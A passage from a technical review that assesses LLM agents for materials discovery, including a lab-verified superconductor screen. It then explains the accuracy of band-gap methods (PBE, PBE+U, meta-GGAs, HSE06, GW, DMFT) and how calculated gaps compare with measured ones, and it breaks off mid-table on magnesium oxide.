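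Other agents that researchers describe as discovering materials choose among known ones. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DREAMS, unrelated to the one by Wang and colleagues. It narrowed 64,071 porous crystals to 11 candidates for capturing carbon dioxide from wet flue gas. Chemists had already made all 11 for other studies, and the capture performance is simulated. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that searched 28 transition metals for ones that bind carbon monoxide with a chosen strength. The agents needed up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error, but they proposed no new compound.

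The clearest case with laboratory results is ElementsClaw, an agent from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Renmin University of China and other Chinese institutions. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) used it to screen 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of GPU time and identified 68,000 likely superconductors. The language model GPT-5 read the literature, and specialized models estimated energies and the temperature at which each material becomes superconducting (Tc). People prompted the agent throughout, checked its literature findings by hand and made the samples.

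The 68,000 passed two filters, a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin (K) and a classifier score above 0.5. In an earlier stage, 1,524 of about 72,000 structures from existing databases passed the first filter. Published research showed whether 543 of those were superconductors, and only 158 (29%) were. Li and colleagues then trained the classifier on these 543, and it separated the superconductors from the others almost perfectly. Adding the classifier probably improves on 29%, but nobody knows by how much for compounds unlike the ones it trained on.

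The team then made eight compositions, including one the agent had rejected:

| Compound | How the agent arrived at it | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | Variant of a structure that had already worked | Superconducting at 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | New structure from a generative model | Superconducting at 5.9 K |
| HfZr3Re8 | New structure from a generative model | Superconducting at 5.9 K |
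| Hf3ZrRe8 | New structure from a generative model | Superconducting at 5.7 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | Database prediction, with a corrected structure | Superconducting at 3.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | Known compound, not listed as a superconductor | Superconducting at 2.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | High predicted Tc | Formed, but not a bulk superconductor |
| HfZrRe | Rejected as unstable | Separated into several phases |

The team tested the main compounds with X-ray diffraction and electrical or magnetic measurements. Six of the seven compounds that the agent favored were superconductors. The stability estimates also matched the experiments, since all seven formed and the rejected composition did not, but one rejected composition is a small sample.

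The predicted transition temperatures were less accurate. The agent predicted more than 9 K for Zr3ScRe8, and Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 turned out to be below the 4 K cutoff. Zr2VRe3 expelled a magnetic field from only about 0.3% of its volume, whereas a bulk superconductor should expel it from most of its volume. Li and colleagues attribute this to magnetic vanadium atoms, whose effect on superconductivity was missing from the training data.

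Some of the compounds are newer than others. Hf21Re25 was in a database of known crystals, so only its superconductivity was new. HfZrRe4 has the same composition as an equal mixture of HfRe2 and ZrRe2, which the agent had listed as known superconductors in its own survey. HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 are other mixtures of the same pair. If hafnium and zirconium share positions at random, these samples are alloys of two known superconductors, and a Tc near 6 K is much less surprising. The team reports that the diffraction patterns agree closely with the predicted structures. Hafnium has 72 electrons and zirconium 40, so diffraction should distinguish an ordered arrangement from a random one if someone fits both models.

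In July, Zhao (2026) reported in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* that Yu Rong of DAMO Academy called these the first superconductors found by an AI agent and verified in a laboratory. The claim seems fair, with the qualification about Hf21Re25, but all the materials need cooling close to the temperature of liquid helium. In December, Zhan (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, quoted the Nobel laureate physicist Konstantin Novoselov as saying he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery.

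Agents can also run laboratory equipment. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had an agent plan and interpret 18 film depositions. The agent found that the best films grow between 650 and 690 °C. The material was lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO2), a long-known battery compound, so the experiment shows that the agent can work out how to grow a film, but not whether it can find a new material.

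The best evidence on the recipe problem comes from *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026). The team chose a series of layered oxides, some known and some never reported. A chemist and a language model each wrote a recipe for every target, and the team carried out each recipe twice. For known compounds, 83% of attempts with the chemist's recipes and 75% with the model's worked in the first round. For unreported compounds, the figures were 17% and 22%. The differences between the chemist and the model are within statistical error, so the model did about as well as the chemist.

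That is a far better result than one plausible recipe in 500, but the two tests differ in almost every way. The Johns Hopkins targets were close relatives of known oxides, chosen by people and suited to ordinary furnaces. The criterion was also looser, since an attempt at an unreported compound counted as a success if diffraction showed any new phase, even if it wasn't the target. The attempts at Ba2TbO4 and Ba2CeO4, for example, gave diffraction peaks from phases the team could not identify. Neither the chemist nor the model made any of the thicker-layered compounds they attempted, such as Ba3Ce2O7.

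The study produced one new compound with a fully solved structure, Ba3PtO5. In the second round, the chemist's recipe for Ba2TbO4 crystals used a platinum crucible, and the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead of with the terbium oxide. Neither the agents nor the chemist had proposed Ba3PtO5.

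## Checking the approximation behind a calculated band gap

An agent can run every job correctly and still report a wrong band gap, because every functional is an approximation. For silicon, *Implementation of the hybrid exchange-correlation functionals in the SIESTA code* (2026) reports a calculated gap of 0.59 eV with PBE and 1.20 eV with HSE06, while the measured gap is 1.12 eV. Each method's error tends to be in a known direction, and its size depends on the kind of material, so a reader can often judge how far to trust a calculated gap before anyone makes a sample.

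### Why DFT levels understate the gap

The fundamental gap is the energy needed to remove an electron from a crystal (the ionization energy, I) minus the energy released when the crystal gains one (the electron affinity, A). If E(N) is the energy of the crystal with its normal number of electrons, N, then:

I = E(N − 1) − E(N)

A = E(N) − E(N + 1)

gap = I − A = E(N + 1) + E(N − 1) − 2E(N)

A DFT calculation normally reports a different quantity, the Kohn–Sham gap. This is the distance between the highest filled and lowest empty levels of the fictitious independent electrons. The two quantities would differ even if someone found the exact functional:

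gap = Kohn–Sham gap + Δxc

The extra term, Δxc, is the derivative discontinuity. As the electron count passes N, the exact exchange-correlation potential jumps by the same amount everywhere in the crystal. This jump raises the energy of an added electron, but the levels from an N-electron calculation don't include it.

PBE has no such jump. It is a semilocal functional, so it computes the exchange-correlation energy at each point from the density there and how steeply the density varies. One extra electron in a very large crystal barely changes the density anywhere, so PBE's potential barely changes either. Putting PBE total energies into the formula for I − A therefore gives the Kohn–Sham gap again. Cunningham, Grüning and colleagues (2023), in *QSGŴ*, note that in the few systems where researchers have separated the two causes, most of the gap error came from the missing discontinuity and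 not from a poor functional.

The other cause is self-interaction error. In DFT, each electron is repelled by the whole electron density, including its own share. The exact functional would cancel this self-repulsion, as it must in a hydrogen atom, where there is no second electron to repel the first. PBE cancels only part of it. The remainder shrinks when an electron spreads out, so PBE spreads d and f electrons too widely and places their filled levels too high. The error is limited in silicon, whose outer electrons are already spread out, but in some magnetic oxides it removes the calculated gap altogether.

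### PBE and PBE+U

Of the methods commonly used to calculate gaps, PBE needs the least computation. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) reports that LDA, a still simpler method that uses only the electron density at each point, gives gaps about 50% too small on average. PBE gives somewhat larger gaps, but they were still off by 1.76 eV on average in the QMatSuite test. The real gap is probably larger than the one PBE gives, and a material that PBE predicts to be a metal may be an insulator.

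PBE+U adds an energy penalty to chosen d or f orbitals. In its simplest form, a special case of the expression in Agapito, Curtarolo and Buongiorno Nardelli's *Reformulation of DFT+U as a pseudo-hybrid Hubbard density functional* (2014), the energy is:

E(PBE+U) = E(PBE) + (U/2) × sum of n(1 − n)

The sum runs over the chosen orbitals, and n is the fraction of each orbital that is filled. The penalty is zero for a full or empty orbital and largest for a half-full one, so it favors localizing electrons on particular atoms. It also shifts each orbital's level by U(½ − n). With U = 4 eV, a full d level drops by 2 eV and an empty one rises by 2 eV, so the distance between them grows by 4 eV.

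The +U correction takes little more computing time than PBE alone. It has no meaningful average error, because the calculated gap depends on the choice of U. It also doesn't help with a material like silicon, which has no d or f electrons near the gap.

### Meta-GGAs: r2SCAN, mBJ and LAK

Meta-GGAs also use the kinetic-energy density, τ, which depends on the electrons' orbitals as well as on their density. The functional combines it into an indicator:

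α = (τ − τ_W) / τ_unif

Here τ_W is the value τ would have if a single orbital held all the density at that point, and τ_unif is the value of τ in a uniform electron gas of the same density. So α is 0 where one orbital dominates and 1 where the electrons resemble a uniform gas. Because the energy now depends on the orbitals, the distance between the levels can include part of the discontinuity that PBE lacks. The computing time stays close to PBE's.

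r2SCAN is a good functional for energies and structures but not for gaps. Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, found an average error of 1.26 eV on 24 solids. Its close relative SCAN has an average error of about 0.8 eV on a set of 472 solids in *Semilocal exchange-correlation potentials for solid-state calculations* (2019), and 1.54 eV on a different set of 76 in *Exchange-hole model for modified SCAN meta-GGA functional* (2026). On the 76 solids, the average size of SCAN's error equals its average shortfall to three decimal places, which means that it underestimated essentially every gap.

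Making a meta-GGA respond more strongly to α increases the calculated band gap. Adhikari and colleagues had a language-model agent search for such changes to r2SCAN. The best result, r2SCAN+, cut the error on the 24 solids to 0.96 eV, but the accuracy of its lattice constants dropped to about that of PBE. The paper describes the same trade-off in LAK, a recent meta-GGA designed without an agent, which predicts gaps about as well as HSE06 with only the compute of a semilocal calculation. LAK is therefore good for a quick second estimate of a gap, but r2SCAN is safer for the geometry.

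The TB-mBJ potential (mBJ) gives still more accurate gaps, with an average error of 0.50 eV on 471 of the 472 solids, though its developers fitted it to measured gaps. It has no matching energy formula, so it can't reliably relax a structure, and it can't show which magnetic order has the lowest energy. An mBJ gap therefore always relies on another functional for the structure and the magnetic order.

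### HSE06

Exact exchange, which comes from the older Hartree–Fock method, cancels each electron's self-repulsion completely. Used alone, it overshoots. For nickel oxide (NiO), *Extended DFT+U+V method with on-site and inter-site electronic interactions* (2009) notes that pure Hartree–Fock gives too large a gap, while hybrid functionals, which mix in only a fraction of exact exchange, come closer. HSE06 is a hybrid that uses a quarter, and only at short range:

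E_xc = ¼ E_x(exact, short range) + ¾ E_x(PBE, short range) + E_x(PBE, long range) + E_c(PBE)

E_x is the exchange energy and E_c the correlation energy. Restricting exact exchange to short range roughly imitates how other electrons in a solid weaken the interaction between two distant ones. On the 472 solids, HSE06 is much more accurate than PBE0, which uses the same quarter at every distance.

HSE06 is much slower than PBE, because the program has to calculate exchange between pairs of electron states throughout the crystal. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026), hybrids are generally too slow for studies that need many gap calculations. The guide gives HSE06's average error on the 472 solids as 0.53 eV, or about 31%.

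That figure slightly overstates HSE06's accuracy because the set contains many materials with gaps near 2 eV, where its errors are small in absolute terms. On the set of 76 solids, its average error is 0.84 eV, and it underestimates the gap by 0.70 eV on average. For transition-metal oxides and chalcogenides, *Efficient Estimation of Band Gaps in Transition-Metal Oxides and Chalcogenides* (2013) reports that HSE06 and mBJ are accurate to within about 25%, which is good enough to screen candidates but not to match experiments closely.

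The fixed quarter of exact exchange in a hybrid functional is also a weakness. Mandal, Haule and colleagues (2019) point out in *Systematic beyond-DFT study of binary transition metal oxides* that researchers treat this fraction as adjustable, usually between 0.2 and 0.45. A band gap calculated with an unusual fraction therefore needs the same explanation as one calculated with an unusual U.

### GW

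GW calculates what DFT leaves out, which is the energy to add or remove one electron while all the others respond. The name comes from its two ingredients. G describes how an added electron, or the hole left by a removed one, moves through the crystal, and W is the electrical repulsion after the other electrons have weakened it. HSE06 assumes the same mixture for every material, whereas GW calculates how strongly each material's electrons screen a charge. The usual version corrects each DFT level once:

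E = ε + Z ⟨φ| Σ(ε) − V_xc |φ⟩

The correction starts from the DFT level ε and its orbital φ. It replaces the DFT exchange-correlation potential V_xc with the GW term Σ and scales the difference between the two by a factor Z, which is below 1 because Σ changes with energy. This one-step version is called G0W0.

Großmann and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of GW with DFT so far. They used the same 472 solids, all nonmagnetic, with their experimental crystal structures. GW needed too much computation for the larger cells, so they also compared every method on the 94 materials for which all the calculations finished. Errors are in eV, and a negative average means the method underestimates gaps.

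| Method | Average error, 94 materials | Average size of error, 94 materials | Average size of error, all materials finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBJ | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 (471) |
| HSE06 | −0.68 | 0.82 | 0.53 (472) |
| G0W0 from PBE, simplified screening | −0.23 | 0.57 | 0.60 (301) |
| G0W0 from LDA, simplified screening | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.54 (286) |
| G0W0 from LDA, full screening | +0.06 | 0.31 | 0.37 (156) |
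| QSGW | +0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 (154) |
| QSGŴ | +0.13 | 0.30 | 0.31 (101) |

"Simplified screening" means a plasmon-pole model, which uses a short formula for how the screening varies with frequency. The full version computes that variation numerically. QSGW repeats the calculation until the result no longer depends on the starting functional. QSGŴ also includes the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves, which strengthens the screening.

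So the label "GW" in an announcement isn't enough to judge how accurate a gap is. The kind of GW that takes the least computation was about as accurate as mBJ, and QSGW overestimated gaps by about 15%. G0W0 with full screening came close to the best method, partly because two errors in the screening largely cancel on average. LDA's gaps are too small, which makes the screening too strong, while the formula for W leaves out the electron–hole attraction, which makes the screening too weak. These errors don't largely cancel in every material. In scandium nitride, for instance, the G0W0 gap is about as far below the QSGŴ gap as the QSGW gap is above it.

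In the same comparison, HSE06 has a percentage error of 31% and G0W0 from LDA with simplified screening has 39%, although their errors in eV are almost equal. Großmann and colleagues advise against using percentage errors because percentages favor methods that underestimate the gap and because a few narrow-gap materials can dominate the average.

The computing time of an ordinary GW program grows as the fourth power of the number of atoms in the cell, so doubling the cell, as antiferromagnetic order often requires, multiplies the time by 16. Großmann and colleagues limited the plasmon-pole runs to 12 atoms per cell and the other kinds of run to six, and QSGŴ still finished for only 101 of 171 materials. The whole study took several million CPU hours.

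GW fails in a few recognizable situations:

- The starting functional gives a metal. For silver fluoride (AgF), G0W0 from LDA gives 0.91 eV, while the measured gap is 2.8 eV and QSGW gives 3.18 eV.
- The highest filled levels are d levels whose energy hardly varies across the crystal. QSGŴ gives copper chloride (CuCl) 2.84 eV, against a measured 3.4 eV.
- The compound contains heavy elements and the calculation leaves out spin–orbit coupling, the link between an electron's spin and its motion. Including it lowers the QSGŴ gap of lead telluride (PbTe) from 0.89 to 0.34 eV. The measured gap is 0.19 eV.

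For several other outliers, the recorded measurement was probably of a different kind of gap. All of these averages come from nonmagnetic materials, so they don't apply to a new magnetic oxide.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

PBE+U and HSE06 give each d orbital a fixed average filling. In strongly correlated materials, where the repulsion between d electrons dominates, the filling fluctuates as electrons hop on and off each atom, and this affects the energy levels. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) fully treats the interactions within one atom's d shell, which exchanges electrons with a bath that represents the rest of the crystal. It adjusts the bath until this atom behaves like the average atom in the crystal.

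DMFT can therefore produce a gap without magnetic order, which the static methods often can't. This matters because the gap and atomic moments of NiO hardly change above the temperature at which its magnetic order disappears (*DMFTwDFT*, 2020).

No large benchmark gives an average error for DMFT. The most useful test is by Mandal and colleagues, who applied six methods to the antiferromagnetic oxides MnO, NiO, FeO and CoO. They compared the results with photoemission, which measures the energies of filled levels, and inverse photoemission, which measures those of empty levels. PBE, mBJ and a GW calculation starting from LDA all wrongly predicted that FeO and CoO are metals. PBE+U predicted that they are insulators, but used a separate U for each compound. Only DMFT and the hybrid functional B3LYP predicted that all four oxides are insulators without tuning a parameter for each compound. For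 NiO, DMFT put the first peak in light absorption at 4.6 eV, compared with 4.9 eV in experiment.

DMFT still needs a U, and a second parameter, J, for the exchange between electrons on the same atom. *Density functional theory plus dynamical mean field theory* (2022) found that the calculated spectra of MnO and NiO also depended on the DFT program and the algorithm used for the single-atom problem. DMFT takes a lot of computation, but it is now practical for screening. According to WVU's *Mandal's hunt for novel quantum materials published in Physical Review Letters*, a team from West Virginia and Rutgers universities used DFT with DMFT to screen more than 2,000 candidate magnets.

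### Five materials, several answers

The methods agree far better on some materials than on others. The table gives gaps in eV, with a dash where the sources give no value. The PBE, HSE06 and measured gaps for silicon come from the SIESTA paper, and the metallic GW result for CoO comes from Mandal and colleagues. The measured gap of zinc oxide is the standard textbook value, and the rest come from Cunningham and colleagues.

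| Method | Silicon | ZnO | MnO | NiO | CoO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE (silicon) or LDA (oxides) | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 0.55 | metal |
| HSE06 | 1.20 | – | – | – | – |
| One-step GW from LDA | – | 3.13 | 1.54 | far too small | metal |
| QSGW | – | 4.12 | 3.77 | 5.03 | 4.00 |
| QSGŴ | 1.08 | 3.61 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 3.28 |
| Measured | 1.12 | about 3.4 | 3.0–3.9 | 4.0–4.3 | about 2.6 |

Every calculated gap for silicon is within about 0.5 eV of experiment, but those for NiO range from 0.55 to 5.03 eV. The method with the best average on nonmagnetic solids misses NiO by about 0.8 to 1.1 eV. Its value for CoO is about 0.7 eV above the measured one, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the measured value is too low and theirs is close to the truth. HSE06 would also be off by about 1 eV for NiO if its typical 25% error holds there. None of these methods has therefore been shown to be accurate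 enough to justify reporting the gap of a new magnetic oxide to two decimal places.

Even in LDA, the lowest row of the ladder, the calculated gap depends on the magnetic order. With alternating moments, LDA gives NiO a gap of 0.55 eV. *Density functional theory plus dynamical mean field theory* describes NiO as a metal in LDA, presumably because that calculation included no magnetic order.

### How far U moves the gap

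The level shift U(½ − n) gives an estimate of how the gap changes with U. If the highest filled level and the lowest empty level are both d levels, the gap grows by about 1 eV for each 1 eV of U. If the highest filled level is an oxygen level and the lowest empty one is a d level, the gap grows by about half as much. If neither is a d level, U has almost no direct effect on the gap. These estimates are rough because the levels mix and the mixture changes with U.

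NiO and CoO are close to the oxygen-to-d case. In MnO, the lowest empty level in QSGŴ is an s level, so a larger U raises the empty d levels without moving the upper edge of the gap. The calculated gap depends on the choice of U if it rises steadily with U, and on other parts of the calculation if it levels off.

The effect is large for CoO, which is a metal in PBE calculations but an insulator in those of Mandal and colleagues with U = 6.88 eV. *Influence of ligand field and correlation on the electronic structure* (Mutter, Lechermann and colleagues, 2026) varies U within DMFT and also collects earlier DMFT results. The last column gives the distance between the highest filled peak and the lowest empty peak in the spectrum, which is larger than the gap because the peaks have width.

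| DMFT calculation of CoO | U (eV) | J (eV) | Peak distance (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutter and colleagues | 6 | 0.9 | no gap |
| Mutter and colleagues | 9 | 1.0 | a gap opens |
| Mutter and colleagues, with a correction for oxygen | 9 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Earlier study | 6 | 1.0 | about 2.5 |
| Earlier study | 8 | 0.9 | about 2.5 |
| Earlier study | 8 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Earlier study | 8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Measured | | | 5.3 to about 6 |

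Raising U from 6 to 9 eV increased the separation between the centers of the filled and empty cobalt levels from 7.1 to 9.6 eV. But U alone doesn't determine the result. Three earlier studies with U = 8 eV gave results that differ by 1.3 eV, and one with U = 6 eV matches the lowest of them. Applying U only to the metal can't correct the self-interaction error in oxygen's electrons. The oxygen correction reduces that error, and it brought the result close to experiment.

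Researchers choose U in several ways:

- They fit it to a measurement, such as the gap or formation energy of a known compound. A new compound has no measurements, so the value has to come from a close relative with the same element in the same charge state and similar surroundings.
- They calculate it by linear response, which changes the charge on one atom slightly and measures how sharply the energy curves. Agapito and colleagues warn that this becomes unreliable when the d shell is full, because a full shell hardly responds.
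- They calculate how much the other electrons weaken the repulsion within the shell, in a method called the constrained random-phase approximation.
- They compute U from the compound's own electron states during the DFT run, as the ACBN0 functional of Agapito and colleagues does. Its average error in *A benchmark of first-principles methods for accurate prediction of semiconductor band gaps* (2022) was 0.48 eV, slightly better than mBJ (0.51 eV) and G0W0 starting from PBEsol (0.57 eV).
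- They estimate it. Mutter and colleagues lowered U from 10 eV for nickel to 9 eV for cobalt because cobalt's nucleus holds its d electrons less tightly, and they checked the choice against calculated values.

Agapito and colleagues note that linear response and the constrained random-phase approximation give different values of the Hubbard U for the same material, partly because there is no unique definition of which electrons count as localized. Published DMFT studies of NiO use values from 7 to 10 eV.

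For a new compound, the agent should calculate the gap at several values of U across the range that these methods support and report the full range of gaps. If the gap runs from 1.5 to 2.8 eV, the agent should predict that range, however precise each calculation is.

### A procedure for checking a gap

1. Find out which orbitals form the edges of the gap. The report should include a density of states, a plot of how many levels lie at each energy, divided by element and orbital type. Without it, nobody can tell which of the errors above applies.
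2. Accept HSE06 on its own if the compound has no partly filled d or f shell and the claim would survive an error of 0.5 to 0.8 eV. A claim that a compound with a 4 eV HSE06 gap is an insulator passes easily. A claim that a gap of 1.4 eV suits a solar cell doesn't.
3. Ask for GW if the claim depends on a few tenths of an eV, if the gap is wide, or if PBE gives a metal where HSE06 gives a gap. The report should name the starting functional and the treatment of screening. If PBE gives a metal, the calculation should be self-consistent or start from a functional that already has a gap.
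4. If the compound has a partly filled d or f shell, ask for the U scan and for a method without a fitted U, such as a hybrid or QSGW. If the material will be used above its magnetic ordering temperature, DMFT is the more suitable test. *Extended DFT+U+V* notes that starting GW from a DFT+U calculation improved the gap of NiO, but the result then depends on U again.
5. Add spin–orbit coupling if the compound contains heavy elements such as lead or bismuth.

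The checker should also use the additional method to re-test the geometry and magnetic order. A single HSE06 or GW calculation on a crystal that the agent relaxed with PBE or PBE+U keeps any errors in structure or magnetic order from that relaxation. In vanadium dioxide (VO2), Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-temperature structure has a gap because its vanadium atoms pair up, without any magnetism. In a related structure where only half of the vanadium atoms pair up, the calculation gives a metal if magnetism is left out and a gap of 0.7 eV if the order is antiferromagnetic. A checker who kept the wrong structure or order would get the wrong answer with any functional. Geometry also matters in copper sulfide (Cu2S), which is a semimetal in QSGW in its ideal structure but has a narrow gap when its atoms shift slightly.

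Changing U can also change which magnetic order has the lowest energy. In the simplest model of an antiferromagnet, the coupling between neighboring moments weakens as U grows, so the ranking of orders close in energy can change. Relaxing every order with HSE06 often takes too much computing time. A reasonable minimum is to relax the two lowest-energy orders with both PBE+U and r2SCAN, compare their energies in HSE06, and calculate the gap for each.

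Agreement between related methods is weak evidence, because they can share an error. PBE+U and HSE06 both take their correction from Hartree–Fock exchange, and if someone chose U to match an HSE06 gap, the two agree by construction. In the 2022 benchmark, HSE06 came within about 0.30 eV of G0W0 on average across 114 compounds, but both methods mostly gave gaps below the measured ones. For copper selenide (Cu2Se), Großmann and colleagues cite two calculations that added U = 4 eV to different functionals, mBJ and HSE06. Both gave a gap of 0.5 eV, but the measured gap is 1.2 eV.

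Comparing two methods is a better check when they usually err in opposite directions. HSE06 tends to underestimate band gaps and QSGW tends to overestimate them, so a value is more credible if they agree. Even three methods can agree on a wrong answer when they share a weakness. For example, PBE, mBJ and GW starting from LDA all wrongly predicted that CoO is a metal.

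## Comparing a calculated band gap with a measured one

Calculated and measured band gaps need adjusting before they can be compared. A calculation normally describes a perfect crystal with its atoms fixed in place, while a measurement describes one sample at one temperature. Different experiments also measure different quantities. In some oxides these differences add up to more than 0.5 eV, which is larger than the average error of the best methods in the previous section.

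### What each measurement yields

Most published gaps come from light absorption. A crystal absorbs light strongly once each photon carries enough energy to lift an electron across the gap. A gap is direct if the electron can cross it without changing its momentum, and indirect if a vibration of the crystal has to supply the momentum. For an ideal crystal, the absorption coefficient α just above the gap follows a simple rule, where hν is the photon energy:

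direct gap: α × hν is proportional to (hν − gap)^(1/2)

indirect gap: α × hν is proportional to (hν − gap)²

In a Tauc plot, the researcher plots (α × hν)² for a direct gap, or (α × hν)^(1/2) for an indirect one, against photon energy, and extends the straight part of the curve down to zero to find the gap. A calculation normally reports the smaller of the direct and indirect gaps. Absorption across an indirect gap is weak, so a thin film may show only a larger direct gap, which should then be compared with the calculated direct gap.

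A Tauc plot does not show which formula applies. Klein, Kampermann and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of the Tauc Plot Method*, applied the indirect and direct formulas to the same titanium dioxide powder and got 2.9 eV and 3.3 eV, respectively. The powder was a mixture of two crystal forms with overlapping absorption, so neither number is the gap of either form.

The Tauc method is least reliable for magnetic oxides. The cobalt oxide Co3O4 has four absorption peaks between 0.82 and 2.81 eV instead of a single edge, because the light moves electrons between particular ions. Published Tauc gaps for Co3O4 and for NiO each vary by about 2 eV. Klein and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the method on such compounds. Where there is a single edge but the formulas don't fit, they recommend reporting the energies at its steepest point and where absorption reaches 10% and 90%.

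A Tauc plot tends to underestimate the band gap, even in ordinary semiconductors. *Optical Spectroscopy Methods for Determining Semiconductor Bandgaps* (Zhang, 2025) cites a plot that gave 1.39 eV for doped gallium arsenide (GaAs) at room temperature, whereas a sharper feature in the spectrum of a better crystal gives 1.425 eV. Klein and colleagues get about 1.42 eV from a Tauc plot of GaAs, so the method can work when the crystal is good.

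The other common measurements have different weaknesses:

- Ellipsometry measures how reflection changes the polarization of light, and the researcher fits a model of the material's optical response to the result. It works on samples too thick for light to pass through and helps to identify individual absorption peaks. The gap depends on the fitted model, including its treatment of the surface.
- Photoemission with inverse photoemission gives the fundamental gap, which GW also calculates. Both techniques probe mainly the surface, and their precision can be poor. The measured gap of titanium dioxide that *Reproducibility in G0W0 Calculations for Solids* (2019) uses for comparison is 3.3 ± 0.5 eV.
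- Transport measurements record how conductivity rises with temperature. In a pure semiconductor, the activation energy is about half the gap. If impurities supply the electrons, it is instead the energy needed to free an electron from an impurity. In oxides such as NiO, electrons hop between metal ions, and the activation energy includes the barrier to each hop. An activation energy can therefore show that a compound isn't a metal, but it seldom gives a reliable gap.

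Light also creates an electron and a hole together, and the two attract each other. The bound pair is an exciton, and its binding energy is the difference between the two kinds of gap:

optical gap = fundamental gap − exciton binding energy

The exciton binding energy is 0.004 eV in GaAs, about 0.02 eV in gallium nitride and 0.06 eV in zinc oxide. According to *Extensive Benchmarking of DFT+U Calculations for Predicting Band Gaps* (2021), it is small in most inorganic semiconductors but can be substantial in organic ones. A GW gap can be compared directly with a photoemission measurement, but the binding energy has to be subtracted from it before it is compared with an absorption measurement.

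### Vibration, temperature and heavy elements

Atoms in a crystal keep moving even at absolute zero, and this zero-point vibration usually narrows the gap. In an ionic crystal, an added electron attracts the positive ions around it and repels the negative ones, which lowers the electron's energy. Miglio, Brousseau-Couture and colleagues (2020), in *Predominance of non-adiabatic effects in zero-point renormalization of the electronic band gap*, calculated the zero-point correction to the gap for 30 materials. In the oxides it ranged from −0.16 eV for zinc oxide to −0.70 eV for beryllium oxide.

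Researchers can check such corrections by measuring the gap in samples made from different isotopes and extrapolating to infinitely heavy atoms, which would not move. For zinc oxide, this gives −0.164 eV, compared with the calculated −0.157 eV. A separate calculation in *Zero-point Renormalization of the Band Gap of Semiconductors and Insulators* (2022) gives −0.175 eV. Some calculations freeze the atoms in displaced positions, which leaves out the slow response of the ions to the electron. This gives only −0.057 eV for zinc oxide, so a report that includes a vibrational correction should name the method.

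Zero-point vibration also expands the crystal slightly, which changes the gap. A calculation that used measured lattice constants already includes this expansion, so subtracting its effect on the gap would count it twice.

Heating usually narrows the gap further. Between near absolute zero and room temperature, the gap of silicon falls from 1.17 to 1.12 eV, and the optical gap of GaAs falls from 1.515 to 1.425 eV. Halide perovskites, which are solar-cell materials, are an exception, because their atoms move so far from their ideal positions that the ideal structure is a poor model. Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa (2026), in *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost*, calculated gaps for 11 perovskite compositions with a fast correction to a meta-GGA functional. The gaps calculated for the ideal cubic structures were 0.5 to 1.1 eV below the measured ones. When they averaged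 over snapshots of the moving atoms at 300 K, the average error was 0.05 eV, although they put the procedure's uncertainty at 0.1 to 0.3 eV.

Spin–orbit coupling matters mostly for heavy elements. Across 454 solids, leaving it out raised the average error of Nagai and colleagues' method by only 0.06 eV. It matters much more in the perovskites, which contain lead or tin. With the coupling included, their uncorrected functional underestimated every gap, by 0.87 eV on average. Leaving it out hid most of this error, so the functional seemed fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.31 eV on the same snapshots.

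These corrections are useful only for sufficiently accurate methods. PBE and HSE06 usually give gaps that are too small, so subtracting the zero-point correction moves their results further from experiment. The average errors in the previous section come from comparing uncorrected calculations with measurements, so they already include the effect of leaving out vibration.

### Effects of the sample

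Defects and other kinds of disorder add energy levels just inside the gap, and light absorbed by those levels makes the gap look smaller. Klein and colleagues report shifts from a few hundredths of an eV to several tenths. Adding a lot of iron to titanium dioxide lowers the energy at which absorption starts by as much as 1 eV.

Extra electrons have the opposite effect. They fill the lowest empty levels, so light has to lift other electrons to higher ones. This Burstein–Moss shift raises the apparent gap of aluminum-doped zinc oxide by up to 0.3 eV. Missing atoms can also supply extra electrons, so a sample that is slightly off its nominal composition may show the shift without deliberate doping. According to *Direct optical band gap measurement in polycrystalline semiconductors*, extending a straight line to zero is the wrong method for such samples.

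Other differences between the sample and the simulated crystal also shift the gap:

- Mixing with a neighboring layer changes the composition. Zhang describes a cadmium telluride solar cell that gave a gap of 1.448 eV instead of 1.508 eV because sulfur from the next layer had mixed into the film.
- An impurity phase can absorb light at lower energies than the compound itself, so the researcher needs to identify the phases present before trusting the gap.
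- A film on a substrate with different atomic spacing is under strain, which shifts the electron levels.
- In particles a few nanometers across, confinement of the electrons widens the gap.

Calculated and measured gaps are particularly hard to compare for compounds with half-filled d shells. *Optimizing accuracy and efficacy in data-driven materials discovery* (2021) compares DFT+U gaps with measurements on 11 compounds that the researchers had made as single phases. Excluding the iron and manganese oxides, the typical error was 0.4 eV with U and 1.5 eV without it. For those oxides, the DFT+U gaps were much larger than the measured ones, which the researchers attribute to defect levels inside the gap and to magnetic order. A measured gap well below the prediction for a new manganese or iron oxide could therefore come from the sample, the calculation or both.

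### A worked comparison: magnesium oxide

Published values are available for most of these steps in magnesium oxide (MgO). Miglio and colleagues start from a self-consistent GW calculation that includes electron–hole attraction. The exciton binding energy comes from optical measurements cited in *G0W0@HF and BSE methods in periodic systems from Hartree-Fock theory* (2026).

| Step | Change (eV) | Result (eV) |
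|---|---|---|
| Calculated gap, atoms fixed | | 8.12 |
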